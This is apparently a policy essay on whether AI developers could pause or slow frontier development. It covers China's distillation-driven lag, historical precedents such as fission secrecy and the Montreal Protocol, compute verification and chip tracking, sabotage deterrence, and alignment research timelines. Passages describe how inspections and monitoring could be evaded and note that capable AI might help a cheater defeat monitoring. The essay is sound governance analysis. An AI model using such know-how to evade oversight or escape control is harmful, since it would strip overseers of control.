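ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, examined this possibility in December 2026. It compared Chinese AI developers to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the leader just ahead. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of stronger American models (distillation). They can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets. By this account, China is about six to seven months behind with this help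 and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. Epoch measures from each model's public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the gap.

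The second figure is less certain because nobody has observed China without American models to learn from. It rests on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that gap, or 6.5 months. The evidence on distillation is scarce and includes the Chinese company DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. The analyst suspects that the total benefit of following is larger, because distillation is only one part of it.

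These figures affect how long the leaders could wait without losing their lead. If every American developer stopped today, Chinese developers could use the models already released to reach the same level in about seven months, but would then have nobody ahead of them to learn from. On IFP's numbers, their own computing power would not take them past that level until about month 13. Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, which by this estimate is closer to a year than to seven months. The estimate would be too long if the copied models sped up Chinese research, as Claude has sped up Anthropic's.

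The analyst's main scenario limits American companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. The analyst concluded that the United States would then lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The analysis did not cover a complete stop. In another scenario, companies develop models at full speed but release them later. Chinese developers then wait longer for models to copy, so the true gap might even widen. Delaying release would not reduce the danger from models inside the American companies.

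American companies have also begun to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic reported early evidence that its measures had cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Gray-market sellers in China resell access to Claude, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection in programming, where a customer can still see each action the model takes and test whether the code works. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude, which Anthropic disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. A model would also need those skills to help build its successor.

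### The falling cost of catching up

Even a follower that gets no help is only delayed. IFP's estimate implies that a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power reaches each level of capability 13 months after they do. A sixteenth is four halvings, so each halving adds about three and a quarter months. If this also holds for smaller developers, they are not very far behind.

| Computing power, compared with the leaders | Delay without help |
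|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.5 months |
| One sixteenth | 13 months |
| 1/64 | 19.5 months |
| 1/256 | 26 months |

The delay is short because developers acquire more chips every year and need less computing power to get the same result. For the rule to hold, the two effects combined must amount to a factor of about 13 a year. If a developer's stock of chips quadruples every year, the computing power needed for a given capability must fall by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $100 million in two years and $30 million in three, even if chips got no cheaper.

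By this rule, Yudkowsky's guess of two years is about right for developers with less than a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, and too long for the main Chinese companies. A pause also becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. If five developers can build a dangerous system today and 20 can in a few years, and each has a 5% chance of racing, the chance that at least one of them races rises from 23% to 64%.

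But the rule describes a world where the leaders keep working. Much of the fall in cost comes from their research, which spreads to everyone else. ChinaTalk's analyst acknowledges that Chinese companies have made important discoveries, especially in efficiency, but thinks American companies have made far more, partly because they can run more experiments. If the leaders stopped both their research and their training of large models, costs would fall more slowly and the holdouts would need longer than the table suggests. If they stopped training but kept publishing better methods, they would help the holdouts catch up.

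Automated research could widen or narrow the gap. A leader with 16 times the computing power can run many more AI researchers than a follower, so it might pull away. If the leader then paused, a follower with a copy of its last model could automate research too.

The risk from a holdout also depends on how capable a system must be to cause disaster. If a system somewhat weaker than the leaders' is already enough, the holdout doesn't need to match them. But if the dangerous level is far beyond anything that exists today, the holdout would have to make most of the progress without anyone to follow.

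### The secret of fission

Scientists have tried before to hold back a dangerous discovery by voluntary agreement. In 1939, several groups of physicists were studying fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to keep the crucial measurements from Nazi Germany.

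Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi first answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that another physicist, Isidor Rabi, replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. In March 1939 the group at Columbia University found that fission releases about two neutrons. Fermi still wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

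Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was the one important group outside the agreement. It had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. A friend of Szilard's telegraphed to ask the team to hold back further results. They refused, and on April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments about uranium, and both countries began official research. The French paper may have helped to start the Soviet program too.

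Everyone else's restraint therefore achieved little once a single group had published. The French published partly because Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and because he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They were right about the bombs anyone had then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They also feared losing the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. Above all, they doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

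The French also thought the secret was out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already made their discovery. The US government's official history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French refused partly because they believed that others were already publishing. They were closer to players in a stag hunt who expect the others to defect than to people who would have raced regardless.

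The outcome may not have depended on them. Fermi was a reluctant partner, and German scientists could have done the same experiments. Bostrom and colleagues describe another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, who also saw the possibility of a chain reaction in 1939 and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind for fear of a German bomb, and by their account he prompted the British project. But according to Weart's history, George Thomson had decided to warn the British government months earlier, after reading the French paper. So many people could have revealed the secret that someone probably would have.

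### Secrecy that worked

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Szilard again asked for secrecy and Fermi again lost his temper, but the head of their department persuaded Fermi to keep the result quiet. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons for use in a reactor. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

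That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the editors of scientific journals, proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would pass sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all publication of American fission research, without any help from the government. It came slightly too late to stop a paper by two researchers at Berkeley, who had just published the first step toward making plutonium without realizing what it meant for fission.

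The danger was easier to believe in than it had been in 1939, because German troops were overrunning France. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing because of the war, and Breit needed only a few American editors to cooperate instead of every laboratory. His plan also protected authors' careers, which the French had worried about.

The success of secrecy in 1940 is evidence that leaders can slow a follower, but weaker evidence that they can stop a technology. American physicists withheld their results from Germany but continued their research, and five years later the United States had the bomb. American AI companies that hide their models' reasoning are doing something similar. Such secrecy can lengthen a lead over a holdout, but it doesn't require the leaders to slow down. The German failure also depended partly on a mistake that a more careful team might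 have avoided.

### A treaty with a secret holdout

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to an AI moratorium because governments agreed to give up a whole class of weapons. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969. The convention, which had no inspection system, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its original members.

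The Soviet government secretly expanded its program at about the same time. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines, and employed tens of thousands of people on weapons that used diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992.

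The Soviet Union, a large and capable country, cheated on the ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades while most other countries kept their promise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991. Without inspections, the United States could not convince the people running the Soviet program that it was complying.

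The Soviet program did not end in a global catastrophe, however. A developer can defy an agreement for years without causing the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent, so the argument needs its fourth premise as well as its first. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a developer that loses control of an AI system can no longer decide what the system does. The Soviet government could decide whether to use its weapons, and it had good reason not to, since an epidemic would not have stopped at its borders.

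## Whether the majority can stop the rest

A majority with real power over a holdout can stop it without relying on its agreement or good faith. When the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the other members had to rely on its good faith because they couldn't check its promise. But a government can send inspectors into an AI company, cut off its chips or jail its executives, whatever they think about alignment risk. The second premise, that nobody stops the holdouts, can therefore be false even if no holdout changes its mind.

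### What enforcement requires

Enforcement requires a rule that outsiders can check. A ban on building misaligned systems fails this test because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a developer has broken it. A limit on how many chips a company may use for training is much easier to check, but it could still miss dangerous models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if inspectors could prove that a model's training stayed below some amount of computation, someone would still have to show that models below that limit are safe.

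The expected penalty must also be larger than the gain. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion by racing in secret, but would lose that gain and pay a fine if inspectors caught it in time. If they have a 50% chance of catching it, the fine must be above $100 billion to deter the company. If they have a 90% chance, a fine of about $11 billion is enough. At 10%, the fine would have to be above $900 billion, which hardly any company could pay.

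Inspectors must also catch the company before it has a decisive lead. A developer that controls the most powerful system in the world may be able to ignore a court, and no court would be left to punish it after doom. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to reach a dangerous system, inspectors take six months to notice it, and governments take another three to act. Governments then stop it with three months to spare. If AI doubles the speed of research, the project needs only six months, and governments act three months too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to pace can also fail if rivals take too long to notice a breach.

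### Who pays for it

On the lake with ten boats, a patrol that made everyone hold back would raise each skipper's earnings from $13,000 to $20,000. If the patrol costs $15,000 a year and the skippers split the bill, each pays $1,500 for a gain of $7,000. But no skipper would hire the patrol alone, and each would rather the other nine paid for it, because it protects his fish whether or not he pays. So enforcement can fail for the same reason restraint does.

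Governments solve this second collective action problem at home by collecting taxes, but no one can tax governments. Punishing another country also hurts the countries that do it. If three countries make a product and two stop selling it to a holdout, the third can take all their sales. Trump worried about a related problem in November 2026, when he said that he would accept selling China no chips at all, but that the Chinese would then "make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

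The problem disappears if one party would gain enough from enforcement to fund all of it. If the patrol cost only $5,000, any skipper would be better off hiring it alone than going without it. A large country that believed its survival was at stake would be in much the same position, so the main obstacle may be that countries don't believe the danger is that serious, rather than that enforcement is too expensive.

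### Laws for American companies

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones.

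In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model takes 12 weeks to build the next, a 90-day wait cuts the pace by slightly more than half. A company could release at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day wait, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

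Evaluators inside a company could check this rule fairly easily, because they could see which models its researchers were using. But the rule limits only how often models improve. Each new model could still be a larger step than the last, and researchers could keep working with the previous one during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reported.

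The power to block dangerous models is harder to use well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulating models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later. Companies might then continue as before, but with official approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but doubts that its reports and audits would constrain companies. He writes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it uses in practice, and that outside evaluators at AI companies have not received all the access they were promised.

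Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The threat of prison could deter executives whom a fine would not, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

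The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. The definition in the summary covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a court might decide that this includes models already on sale. An unclear ban is hard to enforce, and the bill would lose supporters if it seemed to cover ordinary products.

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports. But Trump could veto a strict bill, and even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

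An American law would apply to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, including any that would rather race. Moving abroad would be difficult, since Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centers in other countries. The law wouldn't cover foreign developers, and it might exempt a secret military project. Still, the United States could stop most of the world's leading developers by itself. As of early December 2026 it has chosen not to, so the second premise holds for these companies because of a political decision that voters and lawmakers could reverse.

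### Following the chips

A government that can't send inspectors to a foreign developer may still control the chips that developer needs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. A country that controls the supply can block sales to a holdout, or allow sales only to buyers who accept monitoring.

The United States has mostly used the first method against China, and not consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centers. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed,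 a Singapore company that officials suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce handed its investigation to the Justice Department in late 2025 and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist roughly a year later, on November 23, 2026. That delay was longer than the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

Chip controls don't slow American companies. Amodei wants stricter controls because a longer lead would give those companies time to be careful, but they could also use it to keep racing. The controls reduce the danger only if someone makes the companies use the extra time to be careful. Chinese developers can also get around the controls with smuggled chips, chips made in China or more efficient methods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve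 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Monitoring could cover everyone, including Americans. Baker and colleagues divide the job into two parts. Inspectors would check that each known data center was doing what its owner declared, and that nobody had a hidden one. They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features in the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
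- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Suppose each of the six methods has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, all six will miss it less than 2% of the time. But the three that rely on hardware will probably be easy to get around until engineers have done much more work on them. The three that rely on people could start soon, and together they would miss the violation 12.5% of the time. That figure is too low if the same fear of the state keeps whistleblowers quiet and makes staff lie in interviews. The first senior defector from the huge Soviet biological weapons program did not reach the West until 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

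*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hidden data centers would be difficult to find and that inspectors should track the chips instead. Suppose factories have made a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 970,000. If a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips, the missing 30,000 are not enough. But if better methods cut the requirement by two thirds a year, a run would take only about 11,000 chips after two years, and the missing chips would be more than enough. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a growing share of the chips to keep the risk from rising. The paper also warns that very capable AI systems might help a cheater defeat the monitoring altogether.

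### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A treaty between the United States and China would cover nearly every frontier developer. The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

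Trump then announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because AI, which he calls super intelligence, "may be too super". He gave no details, but the announcement was a notable change, since he had argued that regulation would help China win. It suggests that his earlier remarks were a poor guide to what he might accept, but it does not yet suggest that he would accept a speed limit on AI development.

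An incident channel could prevent one kind of disaster. If an escaped American system attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But countries can keep racing without breaking an agreement to talk, so the agreement doesn't restrain anyone.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. Armed forces want some of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and would continue too. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments could eventually verify compliance. They also note that the Cuban Missile Crisis helped bring about cooperation between enemies fairly quickly. An AI disaster short of doom might do the same, but relying on one would be terrible.

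Even with good verification, no court could punish the United States or China. Each could only threaten the other with resuming the race or restricting trade. Those threats are enough in a stag hunt, where neither side wants to race alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threatened harm has to outweigh the benefit of the lead a cheater could gain before its rival responded.

### How the ozone treaty held

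Countries have enforced one environmental treaty on almost everyone. In the 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The treaty required countries that joined to phase out CFCs and stop importing them from countries outside it. It later banned imports of products containing CFCs from those countries too.

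To see how such trade restrictions work, suppose there are 100 similar countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that gives them up therefore loses 9 on balance, though each would gain 90 if all did. Without trade restrictions, no country joins.

Now suppose members and non-members stop trading, and a country loses 0.3 for each trading partner it gives up. If 30 others have joined, a country that stays out loses 9 in trade. If it joins, it loses 20.7 in trade with the other 69 outsiders, plus the 9 it would lose from joining even if trade continued, so it stays out. If 80 others have joined, it loses 24 by staying out but only 5.7 in trade plus the same 9 by joining, so it joins. The tipping point is 65 members, after which every remaining country wants to join too.

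The trade restrictions turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, so the hard part is getting enough countries to start. The negotiators addressed this by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

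AI has one of the conditions that made this possible and lacks most of the others.

| | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the key input | A small number of chemical companies | A small number of chipmakers |
| What a country gives up | A cheap chemical that others could replace | Perhaps a decisive lead over its rivals |
| Result of acting alone | A net gain for the United States, by its own government's estimate | A possible loss to whoever keeps racing |
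| How cheating shows | In air samples taken far away | In chips, electricity use and what staff reveal |
| Damage from one cheater | Small and slow | Possibly doom |

The treaty's members have had to deal with cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The six-year delay in noticing was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers slowly and one country's cheating did only a little damage, but six years would be far too long to notice a secret AI project.

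It also helped that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell replacement chemicals, so a ban did not threaten to put it out of business. The closest equivalent in AI would be an aligned system nearly as cheap and capable as an unaligned one. Until someone builds it, an AI company that accepts a ban on superintelligence gives up the product its investors are paying for.

The Montreal method is most promising against countries that are not yet in the race. The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections and agreed not to supply outsiders. A country that wanted AI for its hospitals and factories would then have a good reason to join, and the number of potential holdouts might stop growing. The method is much weaker against China, which has a huge domestic market and makes its own chips. It also does nothing to make the United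 States slow down.

### Threatening a rival's data centers

If a country refuses to join a treaty and doesn't need foreign chips, another country could threaten to sabotage its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already close to this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened whether or not it kept control of the system, so those rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

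The paper describes a series of escalating responses. A rival would begin by spying, then corrupt the training data or quietly degrade the chips. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant with malware, and finally use missiles. Burying a data center would not help much, because construction could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could attack the site before it was finished. To keep such a conflict from spreading, the paper recommends building data centers far from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response.

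Unlike national laws, these threats reach governments and armies. They also avoid the problem of who bears the burden, because a frightened country can act alone. But the unilateralist's curse applies too. Suppose three rivals each have a 10% chance in a given year of wrongly deciding that a project is about to become dangerous. If their judgments are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one attacks a harmless project that year.

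History also gives reasons to doubt that countries would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It delayed the Iranian program but did not end it.

*Against racing to AGI* also suggests that AI might make data centers much better at resisting hackers and other saboteurs. Only missiles could then threaten them, and a country would have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war with a nuclear power. It would have to decide before the rival finished its project, because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, it could not retaliate afterward.

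A threat also deters only a country that expects to be left alone if it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this point from Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. The paper's speculative ideas include a switch that would automatically cut the power to a country's own crucial military data centers. This would also require inspectors, because the country could still train a new system somewhere without a switch. Small projects, which spies might not find, would escape MAIM, as would any project that looked like an ordinary commercial service.

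### What enforcement would cost

Critics of Amodei's plan think it would mainly protect his company. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, argues that many of the people qualified to audit AI companies have ties to Anthropic. It also quotes a complaint that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. The threshold matters because inspections have fixed costs. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay evaluators $20 million a year, but a start-up might not survive the expense.

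Amodei answers that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for the harm they do even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

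Lawmakers can set the threshold high enough to spare small companies, and have the government choose the evaluators, without first settling Amodei's motives. But as training gets more efficient, a company behind the leaders could build a model as dangerous as today's most dangerous one and stay under a high threshold. The agency would then have to lower the threshold over time, which would bring in smaller companies.

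Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle. If three companies agree to delay their products, customers may pay more and wait longer, which is why the law forbids rivals from restricting output together. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If the government itself limits the pace of development, the companies don't need an agreement with each other. Until then, an antitrust waiver could be useful, and regulators could restrict it to safety tests and training schedules so that companies had no excuse to discuss prices.

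Enforcement also gives the enforcer a great deal of power. An agency that decides which models companies may train could favor the president's friends, or keep the best models for the government. This worry is realistic, since in November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and the board did so. An off switch built into every chip would be even more dangerous, because whoever controlled it could shut down another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and having inspectors watch only very large computing projects. These safeguards make abuse harder, but they also give a holdout's allies a chance to block action against it.

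Finally, slowing down would delay AI's benefits, such as the cures for diseases and plentiful robot labor that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They favor preparing now for a slowdown, with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and deciding later whether to slow down. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would still object if every relevant party joined the pause.

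About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would, as a rough estimate, lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be about 1 in 130. Most people who take alignment risk seriously would accept the delay in either case, as long as it really made extinction less likely. A delay that only slowed the careful companies while a holdout kept going could lose those lives and also increase the danger.

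## Whether money and talent can solve alignment in time

Even if the careful majority of developers can't stop the holdouts, they might still solve alignment first. If they found a reliable method and gave it away, and the holdouts used it, the third premise would be false even though the race continued. The careful developers could afford a serious attempt. Anthropic alone raised more than $81 billion when it went public, and a tenth of that would pay 27,000 researchers $300,000 each for a year. But hiring them all next month might not bring a solution much closer.

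### Work that has to happen in order

Researchers can share out some kinds of work. If a team wants to know how a model answers 10,000 awkward questions, a hundred people can each ask a hundred of them. The steps of serial work must follow one another, so extra people don't shorten it. Nobody can find the flaw in a theory before someone has thought of the theory. Let S be the serial work in years, W the work that people can share out, in person-years, and R the number of researchers. Then

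time = S + W/R.

Suppose S is 3, W is 200 and R is 100. Solving alignment then takes 5 years. With ten times as many researchers it takes 3.2 years, and with a million it still takes slightly more than 3. Suppose also that the holdouts will have a dangerous system in 2.5 years unless someone delays them.

| | Alignment takes | Holdouts take | Solved in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 5 years | 2.5 years | No |
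| 1,000 researchers | 3.2 years | 2.5 years | No |
| 100 researchers, one-year delay | 5 years | 3.5 years | No |
| 1,000 researchers, one-year delay | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | Yes |

The money and the delay are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The benefit of each new hire also falls quickly as the team grows. Adding one researcher to a team of 100 saves about a week, but adding one to a team of 1,000 saves less than two hours. To finish within T years, the project needs W/(T − S) researchers, which is 400 if T is 3.5 and 2,000 if T is 3.1. If T is 3 or less, no number of researchers is enough.

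If S is only half a year, 100 researchers need 2.5 years, the same as the holdouts. Doubling the team cuts this to 1.5 years, so money alone is enough. Whether a worried majority can solve alignment in time by spending more therefore depends mostly on S, which nobody has measured.

Nate Soares thinks alignment depends heavily on research that more people can't speed up. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on side by side. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal because the 25-year pieces would not be finished, even if doing so completed all 900 years of the shareable work. Soares was answering researchers who justify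 work on capabilities by saying that it advances alignment even more.

He thinks that many researchers can mostly divide up the work of studying how existing models behave, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly has to happen one step after another. One of his comparisons is general relativity, which took Einstein years of thought and which a crowd of physicists could not have developed in a month. Fields sometimes also have to wait for a new generation that has learned the old framework well enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such generations, five years won't be enough.

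One reader of the post objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as fast technological progress in wartime suggests. Another commenter answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, an enormous number of engineers could help. On this view, S is large now and most of W comes later, so money would help most at the end.

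A third commenter doubted that developers need a complete theory of alignment. Rough practical methods might be enough to align the next generation of models, which developers could then use to improve the methods before building the generation after that. This works only if the methods stay ahead of capabilities, which the commenter thought would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

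The formula also assumes that researchers' efforts add up. Soares has observed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own lines of research instead of speeding up someone else's. If so, hiring may not finish any one project sooner, but it can raise the chance that at least one works. If each line of research has an independent 5% chance of working, that chance is 40% with ten lines and 92% with fifty. But the extra lines help only if someone can tell which one has worked.

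### Paying for work that few people can judge

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, discusses this difficulty in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He thinks Jeff Bezos could probably cure cancer within five years if he spent a billion dollars the right way. But Bezos doesn't know the right way, and he can't tell the few people who know it from the many who wrongly think they do.

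Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a harsher version of this to alignment in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that a billion dollars would buy "mostly noise", which would drown out the little progress others were making. In his view, most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and the field can't recognize real progress. He argued that hiring famous scientists at $5 million each wouldn't fix this, because they earned their fame in fields where wrong answers soon become obvious, and they may do much worse without that feedback. They also can't tell good alignment work from bad, and neither can the people paying them. He had slightly more hope for large prizes paid after the fact, which would still need a competent judge but would at least give the judge finished work to assess.

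An experiment published in August 2026 gives some idea of how hard the judging is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% on the judgments they felt confident about.

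If one proposal is better and two judges make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means that each is right about 62% of the time. A funder with that accuracy who received 100 proposals, five of them good, would fund about three good ones and 36 bad ones, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. But one model wrote all the proposals in the experiment, and many may have been about equally good, in which case choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The improvement after discussion suggests that funders could do better by having reviewers talk to each other, which is cheap.

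In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's argument, including that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people drift toward more tractable problems. But he thought Yudkowsky had too little evidence to be so pessimistic. Christiano thought that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that the failures of Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, were weak evidence for pessimism because MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

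Christiano made another distinction that bears on S. He agreed that developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but argued that they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers can already produce small, harmless versions of many alignment failures and see which remedies work. He added that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If that holds for alignment, funders can pay for many attempts and keep the good ones.

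Checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one in mathematics, where a computer can check in minutes a proof that took years to find. This is less clear for a claim that a model will still behave well once it can overpower people, because the decisive test comes when the model has that ability, and a failure then could be disastrous. Christiano conceded part of this, writing that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late.

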